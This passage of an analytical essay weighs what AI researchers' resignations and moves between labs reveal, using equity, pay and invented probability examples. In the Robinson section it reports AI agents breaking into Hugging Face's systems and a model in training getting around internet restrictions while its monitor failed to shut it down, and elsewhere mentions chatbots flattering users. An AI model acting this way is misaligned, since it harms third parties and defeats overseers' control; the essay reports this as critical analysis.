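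Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, reported that the team actually got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. If that percentage uses the same base as the pledge, OpenAI fell far short on the first interpretation and well short on the second, but was on schedule on the third. But the third interpretation only works if the team still exists in the fourth year, and OpenAI disbanded it after about ten months, saying it was redistributing the work to other teams.

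Kahn's sources had seen the same events as Leike, so they could corroborate his complaint, which no personal sacrifice could do. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. They were not fully independent of Leike, since people who work closely together often share grievances, but their accounts make it unlikely that he invented the shortage to help a future employer.

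### OpenAI's reply

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X on Saturday, May 18. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces the statement in full. They thanked Leike and listed what OpenAI had done for safety, such as calling early for international governance of AGI and working to release GPT-4 safely. They said their safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model, and that they would accept release delays if a model had not met their safety standard. They also argued for learning from experience with real systems, since nobody had a proven plan for reaching AGI.

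This is a reasonable answer to Leike's criticism of OpenAI's strategy, but the statement does not mention the 20% pledge or the team's compute. The omission is mild evidence for Leike's account, because a company that had supplied the compute could easily have said so. It is not stronger evidence because companies often avoid arguing with former staff over details.

Outside observers disagreed about what the departures meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they might point to a larger divide inside OpenAI, but were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent over the firm's strategy of speed". A commentator in Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a company can close a team and still believe it has a better way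 to do the same work.

OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the company disbanded a successor team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. That July, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to block a product. The reorganisations are consistent with both Leike's account and Chen's.

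### What the move cost

Leike announced on May 28, 2024, that he was joining Anthropic, as Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) reports. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a new team. The team would study how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check unaided, how a weaker model can train a stronger one, and how AI could do some alignment research. His team at OpenAI had published a paper on training stronger models with weaker ones in December 2023. Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024) calls the new job "a similar role".

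| | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Co-head of Superalignment | Similar role |
| Team | About 25 people, disbanded as he left | New team, size not found |
| Salary | Not found | Not found |
| Unvested equity | Lost whatever he had, amount not found | Probably a new grant, amount not found |
| Vested equity | Probably kept, amount not found | None on joining |

Without the equity figures, an outsider can't calculate how much Leike lost overall by leaving, but he probably lost little and may well have gained. He gave up a senior post and a team, then quickly found replacements for both. The post had also become less attractive because Sutskever had left. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win it more compute.

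Any Anthropic shares Leike received in 2024 could now be worth far more than what he left behind, but, as with Kokotajlo's units, the relevant value is the one he expected at the time.

Criticising OpenAI may have cost Leike more than leaving it. He published his posts on May 17, the day before Altman disowned OpenAI's threat to departing employees' vested equity. If the standard terms applied to him, he was risking his own equity, but he may have had different terms, and it isn't clear whether he signed anything.

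### A stake in the competitor

A sceptic could discount Leike's criticism for two reasons. He moved to a comparable job, so he gave up much less by leaving, and he probably received shares in Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks bad. The Decoder called Anthropic probably OpenAI's strongest competitor outside Google, and Fortune suggested that distrust of Altman might already be helping Anthropic recruit researchers. Leike criticised OpenAI eleven days before he announced the move, but senior jobs take time to arrange, so he may already have known he was going to Anthropic.

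The financial motive looks weaker once we estimate its size. Suppose a researcher holds $5 million of shares in the new lab, and a few angry posts about the old one raise the new lab's value by 0.1%. The researcher gains $5,000, and few people would tell a serious public lie for so little. If they also kept $5 million of equity in the old lab, and its value falls by 0.1%, the loss cancels the gain.

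Other motives could matter more. People like to believe they left for a good reason, and they want their new colleagues to approve of them. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they objected to its commercial direction, so criticism of OpenAI would probably have been welcome there. An outsider should discount Leike's general verdict on OpenAI's culture somewhat, but his complaint about compute much less, because other people confirmed it.

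### Choosing one lab over another

A move to a rival can also be more informative than leaving the industry. In September 2026, Benton explained a move from Anthropic to METR, the testing organisation, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Benton wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that "this is not about one particular company". This may be persuasive, but it gives readers little reason to think that Anthropic is worse than its competitors.

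Leike went to another company building the same kind of technology, so general fear of AI can't easily explain why he left OpenAI. He also kept working on much the same research problems, which suggests he saw an important difference between the two labs. The move also fits his complaint about compute, since a researcher who can't get enough of it at one lab would naturally look for it at another.

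However, Leike may have preferred Anthropic for reasons other than safety, such as pay, colleagues or the chance to run a new team. He also knew OpenAI from the inside and Anthropic mostly from the outside, so he might not have discovered Anthropic's faults yet. Nor does his preference show how good either lab was, since someone may move from a bad lab to a slightly less bad one, or from a good lab to a better one.

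### Moves without an accusation

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in August 2024. According to The Decoder, he had been due to take over Leike's position, so he was well placed to comment on the same complaint. In his announcement, quoted by Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in that research.

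Schulman's statement is evidence against Leike's view of OpenAI, though probably not very strong. He gave up nothing by praising OpenAI, and former staff still had a reason to stay on good terms with a company that controlled when they could sell their equity. But he chose to defend OpenAI when he could have said nothing about the subject. Both accounts may also be accurate, because OpenAI may have started treating alignment researchers better after Leike embarrassed it.

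About five months after joining Anthropic, Schulman left for the start-up that Murati later named Thinking Machines. Goldman could not establish why. If moving to another lab were enough to count against the lab someone left, Schulman's moves would count against both OpenAI and Anthropic. Joining Murati also weakens the idea that he had left OpenAI in protest, since Kahn's sources had named her as one of the executives who refused Leike's team compute.

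Andrea Vallone followed Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded a team that researched how models should behave. In her last year, she led research on how models should respond to users who show emotional dependence or signs of mental distress. The subject had become sensitive for OpenAI because several families had sued over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she would work under Leike.

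Her stated reasons don't support treating her move as a second judgement against OpenAI. Field, in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*, quotes her as eager to continue her research and to help shape Claude's behaviour in new situations. None of the remarks Field quotes criticises OpenAI. The closest to a comparison came from Sam Bowman, a leader of the team she was joining, who was proud of how seriously Anthropic took the problem.

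Researchers also move from Anthropic to OpenAI. In February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, would become OpenAI's head of preparedness. OpenAI had advertised the post with base pay of up to US$555,000, Tang notes in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*. In the announcement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI but did not accuse Anthropic of anything. Such moves are now so common that Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, wrote that labs can't get their employees to stay.

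### What the accusation adds

Suppose that a safety researcher might leave a lab for one of three reasons, all equally likely at first: an objection to that lab in particular, fear of AI in general, or a more attractive job. Suppose the chances of going to a rival are 60%, 5% and 90% respectively, and the chances of publicly criticising the old lab are 50%, 50% and 5%. An outsider who sees the move should then believe the following:

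| What the outsider sees | Objection to this lab | Fear of AI | More attractive job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a rival, no criticism | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| Move to a rival, with criticism | 81% | 7% | 12% |

On these invented numbers, a lateral move mostly shows that someone found a job they liked better, unless they also criticise their old lab, which suggests that something about the lab led them to leave.

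The rival-stake objection is that the 5% is too low, because people who join a competitor have a reason to attack their old employer. If 25% of those who leave for a better job criticise their old lab, the probability of a real objection to the lab falls from 81% to 55%. Schulman, Vallone and Scandinaro all joined direct competitors without any reported attack on the lab they had left, which suggests that 5% is closer to the true rate than 25%. But three cases can't settle it, because even if the rate were 25%, there would be a 42% chance that none of the three criticised their old lab.

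Criticism of a lab may concern its public strategy rather than an internal problem, and much of Leike's did. His posts are evidence of an internal problem mainly because they included a claim about compute that other people at OpenAI could confirm or deny. Schulman's and Vallone's announcements contained no such allegation for outsiders to check.

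## OpenAI staff who left for Meta, 2025: quitting for better pay

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up in AI by hiring researchers from its competitors. It hired more than 20 from OpenAI, and some of its offers were large enough to make a person much richer. Pay alone could explain these departures, which makes them a useful comparison for Kokotajlo's and Leike's resignations.

### How many left and what Meta offered

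Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began recruiting researchers personally after the company's latest Llama model disappointed in April. He named eleven recruits in a memo announcing a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Seven of them came from OpenAI, by Siegler's count in *Zuck's Eleven*.

The fullest tally is in a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. By mid-August, Meta had hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and Elon Musk's xAI, and two from Anthropic. Meta then froze hiring in its AI division but allowed exceptions, so 20 is a minimum for the year. OpenAI had roughly 3,000 full-time staff at the time, so Meta hired somewhat under 1% of them, though presumably a larger share of the leading researchers.

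The most widely repeated pay figure, a $100 million signing bonus, is also the most disputed. Altman said on his brother's podcast in June that Meta was offering bonuses of that size to many OpenAI staff, and more than that in annual pay. *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, called it "fake news" that they were getting such sums. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was being dishonest. Bosworth conceded that a few leaders had received very high offers, but said these were complex packages rather than simple cash bonuses (The Decoder, 2025).

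Later reporting supports the claim that a small group received large offers. The Wall Street Journal found that some offers reached $100 million in total compensation. According to The Decoder, Wired's sources described offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. The sources said Meta had made at least ten such offers to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership roles.

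Some of the disagreement comes from comparing a signing bonus with a package paid out over years. A package of $100 million over four years is $25 million a year, about what Meta paid its chief operating officer in 2024. These figures are also for offers. The pay that most of the 20 or more people accepted is not public and was probably much lower.

Both executives had reasons to slant their accounts. One commenter suggested that Altman had named a huge number so that anyone who got a smaller offer would feel insulted, and Beyer replied that it was "a brilliant move". Bosworth had reason to play down the offers because thousands of existing Meta employees were not getting $100 million.

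### When the new employer replaces the loss

Meta also offered large cash bonuses and compensation for the equity people would forfeit by leaving, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. If a researcher forfeits $6 million of unvested OpenAI shares, and Meta gives her $6 million of its own shares and raises her pay by $3 million a year, she is $3 million better off after one year than if she had stayed.

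Meta's equity may even have been better than the OpenAI equity it replaced. Some of Meta's grants vested immediately, according to Wired's sources. Meta's shares also trade on the stock market, while OpenAI's staff had to wait for a tender offer to sell their shares. But OpenAI's shares may have had more room to grow, so switching carried some risk.

The case of Beyer and his two colleagues shows how misleading the forfeited amount can be. They had joined OpenAI in December 2024, when new staff normally had to wait a year for any equity to vest. If that term still applied when they left in June, they took no OpenAI equity with them. This would look like a considerable sacrifice to anyone who didn't consider what Meta was paying. Their exits were also probably closer to one decision than to three separate judgements on OpenAI, since the three had moved together once before, from Google DeepMind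 to OpenAI.

Seniority doesn't make a departure like this more alarming. Wagner (2025), in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*, reports that Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, left for Meta in June and was chief scientist of its new superintelligence group about a month later. A researcher at that level knows far more about a lab than a new engineer, so a specific complaint from them would be valuable. But rivals also offer these researchers the most money, so they are the most likely to leave without a complaint.

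### OpenAI raises its own pay

OpenAI responded mainly with money. Bosworth said Altman was already countering Meta's offers, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. Altman told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but in August he announced a special award for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of full-time staff.

Digitpatrox's *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus* reports that the most sought-after researchers would get bonuses of several million dollars each, and engineers would get hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay the bonuses quarterly over two years, in cash, stock or a mix. A researcher with a $4 million bonus would receive $500,000 a quarter. If the payments stop when someone leaves, as is usual for such bonuses, that researcher would lose $2.5 million by quitting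 after three quarters.

Safety staff were among those eligible. A safety researcher who resigned in protest that autumn might have given up millions more than one who did so in the spring, even if both were equally worried. The difference would reflect competition from Meta, so an outsider would learn nothing new from it about OpenAI's safety practices.

Ordinary equity awards had become very large too. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That was about six times what Google paid before it went public, after adjusting for inflation. Total stock pay equaled nearly half of OpenAI's revenue. What a typical employee would forfeit by quitting depends on how much of their grant has yet to vest, so this one-year average doesn't measure it.

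### The end of the vesting cliff

In December 2025 OpenAI told staff that new hires would no longer have to stay six months before any equity vested. In April it had already cut the period from twelve months, the industry standard, to six (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). xAI had reportedly made a similar change that summer.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that ending the vesting period was meant to encourage new employees to take risks without fear of losing their job before they got any equity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). One such risk could be telling a manager that a product isn't ready to launch. Aschenbrenner's account of being fired just before his own vesting cliff shows how much money an employee can lose by being dismissed before that date.

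An invented grant makes the effect on leavers clearer. Suppose it is worth $4.8 million and vests at $100,000 a month for four years:

| Leaves after | Keeps with a 12-month cliff | Keeps with a 6-month cliff | Keeps with no cliff | Forfeits with no cliff | Forfeits with no cliff and a doubled grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $0 | $0 | $0.5m | $4.3m | $8.6m |
| 8 months | $0 | $0.8m | $0.8m | $4.0m | $8.0m |
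| 24 months | $2.4m | $2.4m | $2.4m | $2.4m | $4.8m |

Removing the vesting cliff lets people who leave early keep pay for work they have already done, but it doesn't change what someone who leaves after two years forfeits. Doubling the grant raises what everyone forfeits, including people who passed the cliff long ago. OpenAI's changes in 2025 therefore made quitting cheaper for some new hires and more expensive for established staff with large unvested grants.

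A vesting cliff also affects when people leave. A worried employee five months into the job has a good reason to wait until the shares vest, so quitting before the cliff is stronger evidence of conviction than quitting the week after. People seem to plan around these dates. At least three members of a team that Meta dissolved in its reorganisation told colleagues they were leaving around August 15, when Meta shares vested. OpenAI's new hires no longer have to choose between quitting and waiting for a cliff, though Jacob Coxon still did at Anthropic in 2026.

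Walker (2025) infers in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that OpenAI would rather see someone leave after six months with a considerable sum than miss out on talent. Andrew Ho, the researcher who urged his former colleagues to sell their shares, left after eight months with his $700,000 of vested shares, none of which would have vested by then under a twelve-month cliff.

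### Vested shares are not cash

Ho owned those shares but couldn't spend them. He told Roytburg that they were "this huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to them. He thought it somewhat implausible that OpenAI's value would double after a listing, but plausible that it would fall by half. If he gave even odds to the shares halving or holding their value, his $700,000 in shares would have an expected value of $525,000, before discounting for the wait.

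The wait has since become longer. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to *IPO前再套现* (李). *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in November Greg Brockman also gave 2027 as the year. A lock-up after the listing would delay Ho's money further.

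Tender offers let some people sell their shares sooner. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, lists three at OpenAI. The first, in 2024, was worth $1.5 billion. The second, in October 2025, was worth $6.6 billion and valued the company at $500 billion. By August 2026, OpenAI had completed the third, worth about $7 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion.

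In the third, OpenAI bought shares from current and former employees, so leaving does not automatically prevent someone from selling. But Ho had told his colleagues to sell "if you're eligible", and he said he couldn't sell his own shares until after the listing. Some former employees evidently don't qualify, and OpenAI has kept the power to decide who does.

| What a leaver holds | Keep it? | When can they sell it? |
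|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity at either lab | Normally no | Never |
| Vested OpenAI equity | Yes, under the company's 2024 promise | In a tender offer if eligible, or after a listing and lock-up |
| Vested Anthropic shares | Normally yes | In stages since the November 2026 listing |
| Meta shares that vested on joining | Normally yes | On the stock market |

Anthropic's current and former employees and some other insiders could sell a combined total of up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that Friday at $88.30. An employee with 10,000 vested shares had $1,115,000 on paper at the opening and $883,000 at Friday's close. Under the 10% limit, that employee could have sold only 1,000 shares on the first day.

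As a company's stock market listing approaches, employees have more reason to stay until their shares vest, because they are closer to being able to sell them. Once they have sold enough to feel secure, they can more easily afford to forfeit their unvested shares, and some will retire or take a job they like better. A burst of departures from Anthropic in 2027 would therefore be fairly weak evidence of trouble there, even if many of the people leaving were senior.

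### Leaving to found a company

Investors can also replace the pay a leaver gives up. Ho left to start a company that will sell training data to AI labs, and within a day it had drawn heavy interest. He believes the labs have made the easy gains, on tasks such as programming where a computer can check the answer, and that further progress needs data on work that calls for judgement. He is describing the industry and doesn't allege an internal problem at OpenAI. His view is also a sales pitch, since his company plans to supply that data.

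The net cost of quitting is harder to estimate for a founder than for someone who joins Meta, because a stake in a new company may end up worthless. But founders presumably leave because they expect to come out ahead, in money or in satisfaction. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Murati's start-up Thinking Machines, at first turned down a Meta offer that the Wall Street Journal said could have been worth $1.5 billion. He later joined Meta, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

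People also leave for reasons other than pay or misconduct. Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, left in July 2026, saying the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some also fear that AI will soon automate much of their work, and want to use their bargaining power while they have it.

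If the public knows only that someone has left, it can't rule out any of these explanations. To infer much about the lab's conduct, it would also need a stated complaint or evidence that the person lost more than they gained by leaving.

### Are unhappy people readier to accept?

In principle, even a well-paid departure is some evidence of problems at OpenAI, because Meta's offers would have worked best on people who already disliked working there. But this evidence weakens as the offer grows, because a big enough offer attracts contented people too.

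Suppose that half the staff are unhappy at a lab with internal problems, against 30% at a sound lab, where people still have bad managers and long hours. Some invented acceptance rates then give the following:

| Pay rise on offer | Unhappy staff who accept | Contented staff who accept | Likelihood ratio for being unhappy | Likelihood ratio for an internal problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 10 | 1.5 |
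| Large | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| Enormous | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 1.02 |

An outsider who thought there was a 20% chance that the lab has internal problems should raise that to about 27% on learning that someone left for a job that pays no more, but to only 20.4% if the new job came with an enormous raise.

Refusing an enormous offer is more informative. In the last row, 20% of contented staff turn it down, compared with 10% of unhappy staff. Staying at OpenAI was expensive for anyone with a $100 million offer from Meta, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was well run. People can love working at a lab that takes too many risks. They can also have other reasons to stay. Some employees told Wired they doubted they would have as much influence at Meta, and others may have had a counteroffer or expected OpenAI's shares to rise.

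Meta hired at least ten times as many people from OpenAI as from Anthropic. That difference alone doesn't show that OpenAI's staff were less happy, because Meta may have approached more people there. If it approached 60 people at OpenAI and six at Anthropic, for example, 20 and two acceptances would be the same rate. Meta also had a technical reason to favour OpenAI's researchers. Zuckerberg wanted to build advanced reasoning models, as Fortune (2025) reports, and several of the recruits had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

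A departure would be stronger evidence of problems at OpenAI if the company had fully matched Meta's offer, since pay could not then explain the move. Bosworth's remark implies that OpenAI made some counteroffers, but it may not have matched every offer. When four researchers left together in June, the OpenAI engineer Cheng Lu wrote of being disappointed that "the leadership didn't keep them". Without knowing who turned down a matching offer, outsiders cannot tell who was drawn to Meta and who wanted to get away from OpenAI.

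At least two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, returned to OpenAI within a month of joining Meta, according to The Decoder (2025). Their reasons are not public, but they probably would not have returned so quickly if they thought OpenAI was dangerously run.

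## Mrinank Sharma, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson, 2026: giving up access and position

Mrinank Sharma, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson resigned in 2026 with public warnings and no reported offer from a rival. Meta's recruits, by contrast, left OpenAI for more money and mostly did not criticize the company. Press coverage gives no figure for the equity any of the three forfeited, so an outsider has to ask what else they gave up and what they risked by speaking.

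### Sharma's letter

Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 and left on February 9, 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He had led the company's Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma's work there included studying why chatbots flatter their users, developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and writing one of the first AI safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

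Sharma announced his departure on X in a two-page letter with footnotes. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises", and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took the second remark as a hint that Anthropic doesn't live up to what it says about safety. That may be what he meant, but the remark is general enough to apply to almost any company with a mission statement. CNN noted that the letter referred to Anthropic only vaguely and didn't say why he was leaving.

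Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for Sharma's research, and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its safeguards more broadly. His letter contained no allegations against the company. Elliott reported for the British broadcaster LBC that Sharma planned to take a degree in poetry and practise "courageous speech".

### Hitzig on advertising in ChatGPT

Hitzig, an economist and poet, spent two years at OpenAI, where she helped shape how it built and priced its models and worked on early safety policies. She resigned on the same Monday as Sharma, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. Two days later the New York Times published her essay, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives the title "OpenAI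 Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit".

In the text that DT Next reprinted, Hitzig argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised to label the ads, put them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT said. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these rules but worried that later ones would not, because the company would come to depend on the revenue. She gave Facebook's abandoned promises on privacy and user voting as a precedent.

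This is mostly a forecast about a strategy OpenAI had announced. She comes closest to describing an internal problem when she writes that OpenAI already tries to maximise its daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. Even here she cites others' reports and says only that the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be under way". She had worked on how the models were built, but readers can't tell whether she knew more than this and kept it confidential, or never saw it first-hand.

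Hitzig also proposed remedies, including a surcharge on business customers to fund free access and an independent board with binding authority over the use of conversations for advertising.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment. Edwards described Hitzig as a junior fellow at Harvard two days after she resigned, so she had probably arranged the fellowship before leaving.

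### Robinson and the safety reports

Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, which he said made him one of its longest-serving employees. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from new models.

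The Atlantic published Robinson's essay on October 3, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes it at length. Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing systems and repairing whatever goes wrong, and that this "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls, but it later reported that a model in training had got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, although OpenAI had designed it to do so.

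Robinson wanted labs to operate like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection so one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or preventing financial collapses. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working.

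An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was strengthening the security of its research and testing environments, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when necessary. With this reply OpenAI partly concedes the point, since a company doesn't make "significant changes" to security it considers adequate. The reply also supports a reading different from Robinson's, that trial and error is working and OpenAI is learning from its failures.

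His essay suggests that OpenAI shares its cultural problems with Silicon Valley as a whole, as Сизов (2026) notes in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*. To that extent, an outsider can learn little from the essay about whether OpenAI is worse than its competitors.

### The missing equity figures

爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted a rule requiring anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. The demand is reasonable, but those figures would mostly show how easily a person could afford to leave. An outsider would also need to know the person's unvested equity to estimate what leaving cost them.

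All three had worked long enough to pass even a twelve-month vesting cliff, so they probably kept some equity. On a single four-year grant with steady vesting, Hitzig would have forfeited half after two years, Sharma three-eighths after two and a half, and Robinson one-eighth after three and a half. Companies often make further grants, so they may have forfeited larger fractions. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so even a small fraction could be a lot of money, but outsiders can't tell how much these three gave up.

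Another reader defended wealthy people who resign, arguing that people without money don't dare to speak and that having money doesn't make what someone says false. The second point is right, but a sacrifice is weaker evidence of conviction when the person can easily afford it.

### Losing access and influence

People who leave a lab immediately lose access to unreleased models, test results and internal arguments. Their knowledge soon goes out of date, which matters a great deal if they hope to warn the public. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted five major models from Anthropic in the year before Sharma left, or about one every ten weeks. What he knew about a particular model's weaknesses was probably of little use by the summer.

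Knowledge of how managers behave stays accurate for longer, but companies change their practices too. Suppose a former employee's account persuades an outsider that there is an 80% chance a lab has some internal problem, and suppose the lab has a 5% chance of fixing it each month. A year later, the chance that the problem remains is 0.8 × 0.95¹², or about 43%. Robinson's account of OpenAI's monitoring could become outdated faster than this, because Pusateri said the company was already changing its monitoring.

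Influence is harder to treat as a price, because it is usually worth most to the people who are most worried. A contented employee loses little by giving up a say in safety decisions. A worried colleague may think that staying is the best chance of preventing a disaster. In the invented example from the discussion of Spence, quitting had a net cost of 6 for the contented employee and −2 for the worried one. Adding a value for lost influence changes the result:

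| | Contented employee | Worried, expects to change things | Worried, expects to change little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost before influence | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Value of influence lost | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Net cost of quitting | 7 | 7 | −1 |
| Decision | Stays | Stays | Leaves |

A worried employee who hopes to change the lab from inside has as much to lose by leaving as a contented one, so an outsider can't infer from either of them staying that they think the lab is safe. An employee who leaves is worried and has also given up on changing the lab from inside.

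Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside. If his account is accurate, he gave up an impressive position but little power to change the company's direction. Admirers who accept this account can't consistently describe his lost influence as a huge sacrifice.

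Other evidence also suggests that safety staff at OpenAI had limited influence. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risk, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was suitable to publish. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its work into other departments. People who stay can also lose influence. OpenAI closed Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and made him "chief futurist", and he left in July.

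Robinson drafted the policy that OpenAI uses to manage severe risks. A successor who cares less might weaken it, and he is no longer there to object. Losing the chance to object could be serious even if he had no hope of changing OpenAI's culture.

### Getting hired again

Companies may hesitate to hire someone who has publicly condemned a previous employer. The best-known critics who left OpenAI in 2024 still found work in the field. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, and Kokotajlo now leads a nonprofit. Brundage, whose criticism was much milder, planned to do policy research in the nonprofit sector and said OpenAI had offered to support it.

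These examples probably make speaking out look safer than it is. All three people were already well known, and a junior engineer who criticised a lab and then spent a year looking for work would be unlikely to make the news. The risk also depends heavily on the target of the criticism. Leike accused one lab of neglecting safety and could join another that welcomed the accusation, but Robinson criticised the habits of the whole industry, so a rival lab might see him as a future critic.

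Being harder for AI labs to hire mattered less to Sharma and Hitzig than it would to someone who wanted another job at one. Sharma was leaving to study poetry, which doesn't require a reference from an AI company, and Hitzig had an academic fellowship.

### Retaliation and legal risk

The most alarming account of retaliation is hard to verify. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide for people in conflict with AI labs, describes a veiled threat from the leader of an unnamed lab, who reportedly said that other people might do unpredictable things out of love for the company. The guide's writer also says that large law firms declined the case because an executive had already consulted them, creating a conflict of interest, and that legal and security costs were using up the writer's savings.

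The writer gives no independent evidence for these claims and was seeking donations and support for a new organisation. The writer also hints, without evidence, that the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher and critic, may not have been suicide. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled that it was. For an outsider, the guide is therefore limited evidence about what labs do. It is better evidence that some people in the field fear retaliation, and even an exaggerated fear can deter someone from speaking.

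Some better-documented disputes involve people who hadn't resigned. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She called this "absolutely false", and OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she raised. These events are consistent with retaliation, but also with a dismissal for misconduct unrelated to her opposition.

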